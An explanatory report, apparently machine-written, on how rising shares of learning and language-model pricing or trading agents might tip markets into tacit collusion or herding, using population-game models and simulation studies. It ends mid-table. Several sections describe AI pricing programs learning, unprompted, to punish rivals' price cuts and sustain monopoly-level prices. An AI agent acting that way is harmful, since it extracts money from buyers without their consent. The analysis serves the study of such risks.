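# At What Share of AI Participants Do Markets Tip into Coordinated Machine Behavior?

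## What it means for a market to tip

In a mixed market, people and algorithms compete with each other. Online shops, petrol stations and stock exchanges have been mixed for years, and the role of algorithms is growing as sellers and investors hand decisions to learning algorithms and to agents built on large language models. Economists and competition authorities worry that these machines may coordinate. Sellers' software may keep prices high without any agreement among sellers, and trading software may buy or sell all at once. The amount of coordination plausibly depends on the AI share, which is the fraction of a market's participants, order flow or capital that learning algorithms or language-model agents run. A market tips when a small rise in that share causes a large and lasting change in behavior.

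Three sellers offer the same phone charger. Ana and Ben set their prices by hand, about once a day. Carla uses a pricing algorithm, which is software that sets prices by fixed rules or by a learned strategy. Hers uses a learned strategy. Counted by sellers, the AI share is one third. Carla's software can respond to Ana and Ben within minutes, but they will not check her price until the next day, and either may cut a price on a hunch or to clear stock. If Ben switches to learning software, two of the three sellers react to each other all day, but Ana can still undercut both. If Ana also switches, every price cut meets an immediate response.

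The price of a charger might rise a little with each switch, or it might stay the same until Ana switches and then jump. There is some reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews research on German towns with two competing petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

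Calling a price "high" requires a comparison. Suppose a charger costs each of three shops €4, and demand falls in a straight line from 160 chargers a day at a price of €4 to 80 at €12 and none at €20. Buyers always go to the cheapest shop. If a shop charges more than €4, a rival can win its customers by charging slightly less, so the price ends up at about €4. This is the competitive price, at which no shop can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of all three shops would charge the monopoly price of €12, because selling 80 chargers at a margin of €8 brings in €640 a day, more than any other price would.

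Real products differ, and each seller has some buyers who will not switch to a rival over a few cents. The competitive price is therefore somewhat above cost but below the monopoly price (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, 2025). Most research on pricing algorithms compares the prices they set with the competitive and monopoly prices.

Three rivals can hold the price at €12 without agreeing on it because they meet every day, so each can base today's price on what the others did yesterday. At €12 each seller earns about €213 a day. If Ana drops to €11.90, she takes every buyer and earns nearly €640, a gain of about €427. But if Ben and Carla respond by cutting their price to €4 and staying there, she loses €213 on each following day, and her gain is gone after two days. With ten sellers, it takes nine days to wipe out the gain, because each seller's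 share of the monopoly profit is smaller and undercutting brings in more. This is why economists expect collusion to get harder as sellers are added, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports the same pattern among language-model sellers. Software makes undercutting less profitable by letting rivals respond sooner. If they respond within an hour, Ana earns the extra profit for an hour at most.

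### Fixed rules, learners and language models

People use "algorithm" for three quite different things, and only two of them count toward the AI share.

A fixed-rule program does what its owner wrote, for example "match the lowest rival price, but never go below €5". *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment with such programs. Two participants each write a pricing program, and a computer instantly runs the programs against each other for 50 rounds. In each round, the lower price wins the single customer. Between the five runs, the participants see the result and may rewrite their programs, which is the only way the strategies change.

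Q-learning is a simple learning method that keeps a table of how profitable each action has proved in each situation. For a seller, the actions are prices and the situation is usually what everyone charged last time. After each sale period the program corrects one entry:

new entry = (1 − *a*) × old entry + *a* × (profit just earned + *d* × best entry for the situation that follows)

The number *a* sets how fast new experience overwrites old, and *d* sets how much future profit counts. With *a* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.9, an old entry of 1,000, a profit of 200 and a highest entry of 1,000 for the next situation give a new entry of 1,010. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry but occasionally tries one at random. Because the situation includes rivals' last prices, the program can learn to answer high prices with a high price and a price cut with a low one. This works as a threat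 to punish price cuts, although nobody programmed it. Q-learning dominates the research literature, but Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that it is widespread among firms that set prices by algorithm.

A language-model agent reads its instructions and the market's recent history as text and produces a price or an order. It does not need a long period of trial and error in the market because it can use what it learned about prices and rivals from training on human writing. Agents with different owners may also be similar, since many are built on models with similar training data and designs. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives this similarity as a reason to expect language-model agents to be good at converging on the same action.

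Records of real markets seldom show which of these a firm is running. Observers see frequent, regular price changes and infer that the firm uses some kind of software, so many figures for "algorithmic" sellers include those using fixed rules and overstate the AI share.

### Collusion among sellers, herding among traders

Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding and punishing one another, without communication or agreement. In the charger market, raising the price from €4 to €12 costs buyers €960 a day. Of this, €640 goes to the sellers. Nobody receives the other €320, which is the value lost when sales no longer take place to people who would have paid more than a charger costs to supply.

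A high price alone does not establish tacit collusion in this sense. Costs may have risen, or the programs may have failed to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Bichler and colleagues define *algorithmic* collusion more loosely, as prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without being programmed to. Buyers pay the same in either case, but the difference matters for prediction. A high price should survive undercutting by a rival if it rests on punishment, but not if it rests on poor learning.

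Antitrust law instead focuses on agreement between firms. When sellers of posters on Amazon agreed on prices and wrote the agreement into their repricing software, British and American authorities treated it as an ordinary cartel. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) notes that pure tacit collusion generally falls outside antitrust rules, so if a market slid into it, authorities would have no obvious offence to prosecute despite the harm. Many authorities doubt that such collusion is common. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) lists their reasons: learning to collude may require long and costly experimentation, market conditions keep changing, and different firms' algorithms may not be compatible.

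Herding, the financial counterpart, means that participants take the same side at the same time, either because they copy each other or because they reason alike from the same information. It requires no punishment, and the traders need not know of each other. Suppose a thousand savers have each given their portfolio to a language-model trader (a trading agent whose decisions come from a large language model), and all thousand agents read the same bad news and sell. Few buyers are waiting, so the price drops further than the news justifies. The agents' own clients lose money, especially those whose orders arrive last, and so does anyone else who has to sell that day to raise cash. Those who have spare money and buy at the bottom gain.

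Agents that trade in the same direction do not always harm a stock market. If they have read the news correctly, their agreement brings the price to its proper level sooner. They do damage when they share a mistake or trade more at once than the market can absorb.

A rising AI share affects these mechanisms differently. One seller who undercuts can spoil collusion for the others, which suggests that little may happen until almost every seller runs compatible software. Herding could begin to matter at a much lower share, because sell orders add up. Ten percent of traders selling together push the price down somewhat, and twenty percent push it further.

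### Share of what?

"Thirty percent AI" can describe very different markets. Imagine a stock with 1,000 investors, of whom 100 use AI agents. Those 100 are small savers who hold only 4% of the capital, but their agents turn over 13% of their holdings in a day, while everyone else turns over 1%. The agents therefore generate 35% of the day's order flow, the stream of buy and sell orders. Suppose also that 70 of the 100 use the same model provider and are otherwise typical of the group.

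| What one counts | AI share | Share of the largest provider's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10% | 7% |
| Capital | 4% | 3% |
| Order flow | 35% | 25% |

A quarter of the day's trading in this invented market comes from what may in effect be a single decision-maker, even though a survey of investors would find AI marginal.

In real markets, the algorithmic share also depends on whether one counts products or sellers. Bichler and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set prices for about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon. In the same data, only about 2.4% of sellers showed signs of using them.

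How to measure the AI share of a market depends on the harm. For collusion, the natural unit is the seller within one narrow market, perhaps weighted by sales, because collusion occurs among sellers competing for the same buyers. For herding, it is order flow, because orders, unlike idle capital, move prices. Capital still limits how much the agents could sell in a panic.

Whether a market tips may depend on how many providers supply its AI participants, as well as on their share of the market. Competition authorities have long worried about rivals who let the same outside firm set their prices, since the firm's software may apply one strategy to all of them or learn from their pooled data. Financial researchers now model share and provider concentration separately. The simulations in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) draw the agents' share, between 0.5% and 15%, separately from how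 two to ten providers divide the customers. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) likewise separates the use of AI agents from how freely they act, how varied their models are, how much they respond to common signals and how much they depend on common suppliers. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026), the critical threshold is a degree of similarity in how the trading systems encode the state of the market, so two markets with the same AI share could fall on opposite sides of it.

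### Four shapes

A graph can plot the AI share along the bottom and some outcome, such as the price of chargers or the size of a crash, up the side.

The simplest pattern is a steady rise, in which each equal increase in the share of AI participants has about the same effect as the one before. Outcomes can also improve smoothly, as in the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), where the gap between price and underlying value keeps shrinking as language-model traders replace traders who buy and sell at random.

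A steepening rise in average prices can look like tipping even when the average has no threshold. Suppose many towns have three charger shops each, shops adopt learning software at random, and prices go up only in towns where all three have it. The share of such towns is the cube of the share of shops that have adopted, so it is about 4% when a third of shops have adopted, 12.5% at one half, and 73% at nine tenths. The national average price hardly moves for years and then climbs quickly, but it never jumps. Prices within each town do jump when the last shop adopts, but the average hides this.

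In one pattern, prices fall as early adopters use their speed to undercut rivals, then rise once enough rivals have software that responds in kind. Online retail is a partial example, because sellers' strategies changed as well as the number of users. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that sellers who adopted repricing tools cut their prices at first, but that later "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise prices in the hope that rivals will follow, pushed them up again. This pattern is still a problem for regulators, because evidence from the early years of adoption would wrongly suggest that the software lowers prices.

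Only the sudden jump can be tipping in the strict sense. Lamberson and Page, in a working paper for the Santa Fe Institute, define a tipping point as a discontinuity between a system's current and future states. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, use a stricter definition that requires a threshold, feedback that keeps the change going by itself, and persistence, which means the change is hard to undo. They call anything less an important transition. Water shows a similar persistence, because it can stay liquid when cooled below 0 °C but ice melts at 0 °C, so the temperature at which it changes depends on whether it is cooling or warming. If Ana goes back to setting prices by hand and the charger's price falls straight back to €4, the market has responded to its AI share without tipping in this strict sense. If the price stays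 near €12 because she too has seen what €12 earns, the jump meets the persistence condition.

The critical share is the AI share at which an outcome jumps, or at which one type of participant starts to earn more than another. It probably differs between markets. Abrams and colleagues note that most thresholds depend on several conditions at once, and for a market these would include the number of sellers, how readily buyers switch and how alike the algorithms are. The critical share is also harder to identify in small markets. With three sellers, the AI share can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one, so a price that rises at the last step is equally consistent with a jump and a steepening curve.

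### What a share does, and where the share is heading

So far this report has treated the AI share as something an outsider can set. Experimenters set it at one third when they put two people and one algorithm in a laboratory market. They learn what happens at that share, but not whether a real market would reach it or stay there.

Lamberson and Page distinguish two kinds of tip. In a *contextual* tip, one variable changes gradually and another jumps, as when adoption rises slowly and the price suddenly increases. In a *direct* tip, the gradually changing variable itself jumps, as when pricing software spreads slowly and then very quickly. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) is the classic study of a mix that drives its own change. In his models, members of two groups choose where to live based on who lives around them, and each move changes the mix that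 the others respond to.

Adoption sustains itself only if the feedback is strong enough. Abrams and colleagues measure the strength of the feedback by the loop gain, the amount of further change that one unit of change sets off. If every ten shops that adopt software lead five others to adopt it, the gain is 0.5, and an initial ten adopters eventually grow to twenty. If every ten lead twelve others to adopt it, the gain is 1.2, and adoption sustains itself until the gain falls below 1 or no shops are left to adopt.

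Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a push of this kind because agents that act and adapt on their own will have an advantage over systems that wait for a human. Pricing gives us a reason to doubt this. If Ben's and Carla's programs hold the price at €12, Ana can charge €11.90 by hand and take every buyer until they respond, so she has no reason to join them. In other cases, software may be worth using only once enough rivals use it too. The smallest such share is called the invasion barrier in population-game theory.

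A market can therefore have one kind of tipping point without the other. In one market, prices might jump only once AIs make up 80% of sellers, but adoption might stall at half because the remaining human sellers earn more than the AIs do. In another, adoption might rise rapidly from a fifth of sellers to all of them within a year without changing prices.

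## Population games: when a rare strategy can spread

Whether adoption stalls or spreads to everyone depends on whether adopters or non-adopters earn more as the AI share changes. Evolutionary game theory studies such questions. Biologists developed it to explain why some animal behaviors spread, and economists later applied it to people who copy whatever seems to work. Its central concept is the population game, which *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) defines as an interaction in a large population where each participant's payoff depends on their own strategy and on how common every strategy is. For pricing, the two strategies might be "run the algorithm" and "set prices by hand", and the AI share would be the share of sellers who run the algorithm.

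### Growth by imitation

Replicator dynamics are a rule by which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With two strategies, A and B, and a share *x* of the population using A, the rule becomes:

growth of *x* = *x* × (1 − *x*) × (payoff to A − payoff to B)

Imitation can produce this equation. Suppose each seller occasionally compares earnings with another seller chosen at random and, if the other earns more, copies them with a probability proportional to the difference. The factor *x* × (1 − *x*) reflects how often users of A and users of B meet, so a profitable strategy spreads slowly when few sellers use it, faster as more do, and slowly again when nearly all do.

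Investment returns lead to the same equation. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), the capital behind each type of trader grows at the rate that type earns, so the type with higher returns gains a larger share of total capital. The AI share in the equation can therefore be a share of sellers or a share of capital.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist a small group of newcomers who use something else. When participants meet in pairs, this depends on four payoffs. Let *a* be A's payoff against A, *b* A's payoff against B, *c* B's payoff against A, and *d* B's payoff against B. B is stable against A if *d* is greater than *b*, because the first few users of A will meet almost only users of B. If *d* equals *b*, B is still stable as long as *c* is greater than *a*.

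Sometimes both strategies are stable. A newcomer with either one then loses money at first, and A can spread only from above a certain share. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, give the formula for this invasion barrier:

barrier = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*)

The numerator is what a lone user of A loses in a population of B. The denominator adds what a lone user of B would lose in a population of A. A strategy that does badly when rare can therefore have a low barrier if it does very well once common.

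### Two stable outcomes or a stable mixture

The Stag Hunt is the standard example of a game in which a strategy's payoff rises as the strategy spreads. A hunter can catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch a stag. If a hare is worth 2 and half a stag is worth 5, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff once more than 2/5 of the population does it. If half a stag is worth only 3, that threshold rises to 2/3. Everyone ends up hunting hare if the share of stag hunters starts below the threshold, and stag if it starts above. In Lamberson and Page's terms this is a direct tip, because the share itself moves away from the threshold in either direction.

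Other strategies become less effective as they spread. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton, 2026) gives the example of students looking for a seat in a library with several floors. If most start at the top and work down, starting at the bottom is quicker, but the advantage fades as more students discover it. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals either fight over food or only display. If the food is worth 2 and an injury is worth -5, the population settles with 2/5 of animals fighting. Fighting does worse than displaying above that share and better below it. The barrier formula also gives this share, but here the population moves toward it from both sides.

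Financial markets may often be of this second kind, because a trading strategy tends to become less profitable as more people use it. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* models a type of trader that has an advantage when rare, and the advantage shrinks linearly as the type spreads. If the advantage starts at 3 percentage points and would fall by 5 points if every trader were of that type, it reaches zero at 60% of the market, and the type stops spreading. The minority game, in which players win by picking the less popular side, is a pure case of this, and researchers have also had language models play it.

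*Incentive Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Blockchain Relayers* (Jebari, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of relayers, which are computers that submit transactions to a blockchain on behalf of users. The system is designed to settle into a mixture of submitting and not submitting. One successful submission earns every relayer a reward, but any relayer that submits pays a cost, so submitting becomes less attractive the more often others do it.

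A market with a stable mixture has no invasion barrier, so AI use would grow from the first adopter and then level off, without a jump in its share. Prices might still jump as adoption grows.

### One algorithm, two kinds of rival

Pricing can produce a barrier whose height depends on how the other sellers behave. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) uses the following market in a laboratory experiment with people and Q-learning programs. Two sellers serve 60 buyers, each of whom buys one unit per round from the cheaper seller and pays at most 4. Supplying a unit costs nothing, and the sellers split the buyers if their prices are equal.

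The algorithm follows a simple rule that Q-learning programs learned by playing against each other. It charges 4 as long as both sellers charged 4 in the last round, drops to 1 after any deviation, and returns to 4 once both sellers have charged 1. Game theorists call this "win-stay, lose-shift". This lets two copies recover quickly from a mistake, since they spend one round at the low price and then return to the high one.

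The profits and barriers below are this reference's own calculations, not Werner's results. Two copies of the algorithm each charge 4, sell to 30 buyers and earn 120 a round. Against a seller who always charges 1, the algorithm alternates between charging 4 and charging 1. When it charges 4, it earns nothing and its rival sells to all 60 buyers, earning 60. When it charges 1, each earns 30. The algorithm therefore averages 15 a round and its rival 45. Two sellers who always charge 1 earn 30 each a round.

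A smarter rival charges 3 whenever the algorithm is about to charge 4, and 1 otherwise. The rival can easily predict the algorithm's next price because it depends only on the last round. The rival then earns 180 in one round and 30 in the next, or 105 on average, while the algorithm still earns 15.

| Average profit per round | Rival always charges 1 | Rival undercuts at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm against algorithm | 120 | 120 |
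| Algorithm against rival | 15 | 15 |
| Rival against algorithm | 45 | 105 |
| Rival against rival | 30 | 30 |
| Invasion barrier | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Against the first rival, the barrier is 15 / 90, or 1/6. If 10% of sellers use the algorithm, they earn 25.5 on average while the others earn 31.5, so adopters abandon it. At 30%, adopters earn 46.5 and the others earn 34.5, so adoption grows. Against the undercutter, the barrier is 15 / 30, or 1/2.

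The algorithm is identical in both cases, so the critical share tripled only because people exploited it better. If a rival could earn 120 or more against the algorithm, no share would be large enough for the algorithm to take over. A critical share measured among inexperienced sellers may therefore be too low for sellers who have had time to study the algorithm.

Whether the algorithm can spread also depends on the number of sellers. Suppose three sellers share the same 60 buyers, and the algorithm charges 4 only after a round in which all three charged 4 or all three charged 1. Three copies earn 80 each. Against rivals who always charge 1, the barrier rises from 1/6 to 1/2, because an adopter profits only if both other sellers have adopted. Against undercutters, the algorithm cannot spread at any share, because one round of punishment is too short to offset the gain from taking two rivals'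 customers. A lone undercutter facing two copies earns 180 in one round and 20 in the next, an average of 100, compared with 80 for going along with the high price.

### From a share of sellers to a set of markets

A regulator may know that half of all sellers use algorithms without knowing how many compete only against other algorithms. If a share *x* of sellers use algorithms and sellers end up in markets at random, the probability that all *n* sellers in a market use them is *x*ⁿ. When half of sellers use algorithms, 25% of markets with two sellers are all-algorithm, 25% have no algorithm, and 50% are mixed. For markets with three sellers, the formula gives *x*³, as in the charger example.

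| AI share (of sellers) | All-algorithm duopolies | All-algorithm triopolies | All-algorithm markets of five | Any size, full clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 10% |
| 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 34.3% | 16.8% | 70% |
| 90% | 81% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 90% |

The smooth rise in the national average comes at a higher AI share when each market has more sellers. The AI share must reach 71% before half of all duopolies are all-algorithm, and 87% before half of all five-seller markets are.

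In the worked example, this delay makes the tipping point hard to see in prices. With rivals who always charge 1, buyers pay 4 in all-algorithm duopolies and 1 everywhere else. At the barrier of 1/6, where adoption becomes self-sustaining, fewer than 3% of duopolies are all-algorithm and the average price is only 1.08. By the time the average price reaches 1.75, half of the sellers have adopted and the rest have a strong reason to follow.

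Adoption is unlikely to be random, though. A software company may sign up every petrol station in one town before it tries the next, or shopkeepers may copy their neighbors. In the extreme case, each market adopts as a whole, and the proportion of all-algorithm markets equals the AI share, as in the last column. Prices would then start rising with the first adopters. If instead exactly one seller in every duopoly adopts, the AI share is 50% but there are no all-algorithm markets.

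Clustering also lowers the invasion barrier, because adopters meet each other more often. Suppose a tenth of pairings always match sellers of the same type and the rest are random. In the two-seller example, the barrier falls from 17% to about 6% against sellers who always charge 1, and from 50% to 17% against undercutters. If more than one in seven pairings always match sellers of the same type, the barrier disappears in both cases and even the first adopters profit. Nowak and colleagues mention spatial clusters as one of the established explanations for how cooperation starts among animals that would otherwise exploit each other.

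None of this applies directly to a stock exchange, where everyone trades in the same market at the same price. A trader's profit there depends on the overall mix of traders, and there are no separate all-algorithm markets to count. Biologists call such cases "playing the field".

### Small populations and luck

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance averages out, which isn't true of a town with ten petrol stations. One owner may adopt software on a whim, and a neighbor may copy it after a lucky month.

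The usual model for small populations is the Moran process. At each step, one participant's strategy is copied with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaces the strategy of a participant chosen at random. The process runs until everyone uses the same strategy. A strategy's fixation probability is the probability that it takes over when a single newcomer starts using it. In a population of *N*, a strategy that makes no difference to payoffs has a fixation probability of 1/*N*, so selection favors a new strategy if its fixation probability is higher than 1/*N*. Knight and colleagues note that the Moran process approaches the replicator equation as the population grows.

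Nowak and colleagues found that a lone newcomer beats this benchmark if the invasion barrier is below 1/3, provided the population is large and payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom. The algorithm meets this condition against sellers who always charge 1, where the barrier is 1/6, but not against undercutters, where it is 1/2. Later research, including *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, extends this kind of analysis from pairs to larger groups.

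The condition that payoffs matter only slightly is important. Suppose ten sellers each compete with all the others in pairs, and the chance of being copied is fully proportional to profit. A lone adopter of the algorithm then has an 8.3% chance of taking over against sellers who always charge 1, and a 1.3% chance against undercutters. Both are below the neutral 10%. Two simultaneous adopters facing sellers who always charge 1 have a 26% chance, compared with a neutral 20%. They initially earn less than the other sellers, 26.7 against 33.3, because each has only one other adopter among its nine competitors. Once there are three adopters, each earns more than the other sellers, 38.3 against 35.

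For any fixed strength of selection, a lone newcomer's chance of crossing a barrier shrinks toward zero as the population grows. So a small local market might tip by accident, while a national market with thousands of sellers would need many adopters at once, or a cluster of them.

### AI agents that never change

In all of these models, an unprofitable strategy eventually dies out. AI agents may last longer because a firm has signed a contract for the software or a platform has turned it on by default. Suppose a platform's default gives the algorithm to 20% of sellers, who never turn it off. In the two-seller example with rivals who always charge 1, that share exceeds the barrier of 1/6, so every remaining seller would earn more by adopting, even though none would have adopted first.

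*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which AI agents keep a fixed strategy while people copy more successful players. They play the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers offer either half or a tenth. Lenient receivers accept both offers, and strict ones refuse a tenth. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, plus AI agents in one role or both.

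The role AI agents play matters more than their good intentions. AI proposers who always offer half give human receivers no reason to become strict, since a lenient receiver gets the same offer. AI receivers who refuse low offers make those offers unprofitable, which gives human proposers a reason to offer more. A third kind of agent offers half only to receivers who would refuse anything less, which rewards strictness directly.

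The number of AI agents needed to make fairness the dominant outcome depends on how closely people follow payoffs. When people copy almost at random, a single AI receiver (1% of receivers) is enough. People sometimes copy it but it never copies them, so it slightly but permanently shifts behavior toward fairness. When people nearly always copy whoever earns more, it takes at least 58 AI receivers (37% of all receivers) or about 8 discriminating AI proposers (7% of all proposers). In that case, unconditionally generous proposers have no effect on their own.

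These thresholds are poor guides to when people would change their behavior, because Song and colleagues calculate how much time the population spends in each state over an indefinitely long history, in which even very unlikely events eventually happen. Their payoff formulas put the break-even points at higher numbers of AI agents. If all the human receivers are lenient, fair offers earn more than low ones only with more than 80 AI receivers. With 58, a low offer earns 0.57 on average and a fair one 0.50. So when a fair and a low proposer compare results under the strongest selection in the study, a switch away from fairness is about a thousand times as likely as a switch toward it. In the case of the discriminating proposers, strictness becomes advantageous at about 25 agents, not 8.

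The model also assumes that everyone meets everyone, that the AI agents do not learn, and that the discriminating agents know in advance what each receiver would accept. Its numbers are less convincing than its qualitative result, which is that a small minority with a fixed strategy can change a population's behavior, especially if the minority punishes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on mixed populations, likewise concludes that small fractions of artificial agents with fixed strategies can substantially affect human behavior. The unsolved problems it lists include differences between agents, the interplay between AI owners, and the weak link between these models and real data.

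### Do sellers copy success?

Sandholm explains that in a game with two stable outcomes, the invasion barrier is in the same place under any steady process in which people move toward the strategy with the higher payoff. But people need some way to find out which strategy that is, and in the pricing example this is hard.

The algorithm never earns more than the competitor it faces. It earns 15 while a rival using another strategy earns 45 or 105, and the two earn the same when both use it. A seller who compares its profit only with its direct competitor's will therefore never see a reason to adopt the algorithm. To see the advantage, it has to compare duopolies and notice that sellers earn 120 where both use the algorithm. Firms can usually see each other's prices but not each other's profits, so they may depend on a software vendor for this comparison, and the vendor has an interest in selling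 the algorithm.

In a model by the economist Glenn Ellison, which Sandholm describes, participants stand in a circle and play only against their two neighbors. If they choose whatever would earn the most against those neighbors, a strategy with a barrier below 1/2 can spread from one person around the whole circle. In the pricing example, a seller with one neighbor who uses the algorithm and one who always charges 1 would earn 67.5 per match by adopting the algorithm and 37.5 by not adopting it. So the first adopter's neighbors switch, and then their neighbors do, provided that the first adopter does not give up before they act. Sellers who instead copy their most successful neighbor would not adopt the algorithm, because they would see the first adopter earning 15.

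Evidence on actual choices is mixed. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) let participants in an experiment hand their pricing to an algorithm that had already learned to collude very successfully with copies of itself. Access to the algorithm did not raise market prices, and in competition with human users it reinforced competition. We would expect this result if the algorithm's share were below an invasion barrier, but also if the algorithm could never spread, so the experiment does not establish that a barrier exists.

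A single-population model may also be unsuitable, because people and AI agents can face different costs or play different roles, and people then cannot simply copy what the agents do. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) finds the one-population replicator equation inadequate for its setting and uses two populations that play against each other. There is then no single critical share, because whether the market tips depends on the mix of strategies in both populations. The paper estimates the chance of each outcome by starting 1,000 simulations from random mixes.

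### Do strategies stay the same?

The least realistic assumption is that strategies do not change. People learn to undercut, which raised the barrier from 1/6 to 1/2 in the example, and software companies can respond with longer punishments. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers and users also discard AI agents that perform badly, and that theorists still have to work out which ideas from evolutionary game theory apply to such agents.

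Some economists therefore study the choice of software as a game, which they call the meta-game, in which each firm picks an algorithm given those its rivals might pick. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) recounts an argument by den Boer and colleagues that rational firms may not all choose Q-learning. If a firm can exploit a rival's program while that program is still learning, a rational firm will do so instead of running the same program. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies the meta-game to programs that have finished training, and examines whether collusion can emerge within a limited time when firms choose among them rationally.

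*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that stable high prices probably require firms to coordinate their choice of algorithm settings. When each firm picks settings in its own interest, prices are noisy and only somewhat above the competitive level. If that is right, the invasion barrier applies to firms that adopt independently, and firms that choose compatible software together can avoid it. Two rivals that adopt the algorithm on the same day earn 120 each from the first round, whatever the AI share elsewhere in the country.

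## Simulations of learning algorithms that set prices or trade

The algorithm in the last section's pricing example had a fixed strategy of punishing any deviation for one round. Programs can learn such strategies by trial and error, without anyone telling them to cooperate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using a simulated market that many later studies have reused.

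### How two programs come to hold a high price

In this market, two sellers offer similar products, and the one who charges more loses some but not all of its buyers. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Both sellers run Q-learning and choose among 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller's program bases its choice only on last period's two prices, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. With 15 possible prices in each situation, its table has 3,375 entries.

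Each program starts with entries that would be right if its rival picked prices at random. After each period, it updates one entry using the rule given earlier. The weight on new experience, *a*, is 0.15 in the main runs, and the weight on future profit, *d*, is 0.95.

The program also has to experiment, because it learns about a price only by charging it. It picks a random price with probability e^(−*bt*), where *t* is the number of periods so far and *b* sets how fast experimentation fades. In the main runs *b* is 0.000004, so the program picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2% of the time after a million.

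High prices cannot last in the early phase, because rewards and punishments have no effect on a rival that prices at random. Prices first fall toward the competitive level and rise later. They can then stay high because the update rule takes future profits into account.

The market's demand formula gives each seller a profit of about 34 per period (multiplied by 100 for readability) when both charge the monopoly price, and about 22 when both charge the competitive price. A seller who cuts to 1.66 while its rival stays at the monopoly price earns about 41. If both sellers keep the monopoly price forever, the program's entry for that price is 34 / (1 − 0.95) = 680. If the rival ignored price cuts, the entry for cutting would climb toward 820, and the program would cut. If instead both sellers charge the competitive price for one period after a cut and then return to the monopoly price, the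 entry for cutting settles at 41 + 0.95 × (22 + 0.95 × 680), or about 676. That is less than 680, so the program keeps the monopoly price.

The programs in the study learned to punish price cuts for a limited time and then gradually return to the old prices. Calvano and colleagues measure the profit gain, which is 0% if sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. The gain was between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and experimentation settings, with 1,000 runs of each. Coordination weakened with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four.

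Two checks suggest that these high prices come from punishment rather than poor learning. When the authors lowered the weight that the programs put on next period's value from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. In the main runs, about half of the pairs ended with strategies that neither program could have improved on, and on average programs earned only 0.2% less than they could have. The authors conclude that even a very clever opponent has little to gain from exploiting a trained program.

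### Programs that meet strangers

These simulations provide little evidence about a mixed market because the AI share of sellers is always 100%, and both sellers run the same algorithm with the same settings and learn together from the first period. Nearly all later simulations use this design.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, is an exception. They gave all programs the same settings but tested each program against rivals it had not trained with. According to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, competitive pricing then replaced the high prices.

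A likely reason is that each pair develops its own pricing pattern. In the main runs of Calvano and colleagues, only 28% of pairs ended up charging the same constant price. The others settled on two different prices or moved through a cycle. A program whose old partner always charged 1.80 may treat a new partner's usual 1.70 as a price cut and punish it. Sellers who buy separately trained programs could therefore still compete at an AI share of 100%, at least until the programs have adapted to each other.

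### One adopter at a time

Real sellers rarely adopt learning algorithms at the same time. Xu's *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals* simulates gradual adoption in nearly the same two-seller market. Both sellers begin with fixed rules, which do not count toward the AI share. One then switches to Q-learning and the other follows later, so the AI share of sellers rises from zero to one half to one.

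Xu tries four rules for the seller who waits:

- **Best reply:** charge whatever would earn the most against the rival's last price.
- **Undercut:** charge one step less than the rival's last price, but never less than the competitive price.
- **Trigger:** charge the monopoly price if the rival has just done so, and otherwise the competitive price.
- **Capped matching:** match the rival's last price up to a ceiling.

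The table gives prices as a percentage of the distance from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Each pair of figures lists the adopter first and the seller who still follows the rule second.

| Rule | Prices with no learner | Prices with one learner | Profit gain with one learner | Profit gain with two learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 0% | 50%, 25% | 18%, 85% | about 90%, little change |
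| Undercut | 0% | 100%, 92% | 84%, 115% | about 85% each |
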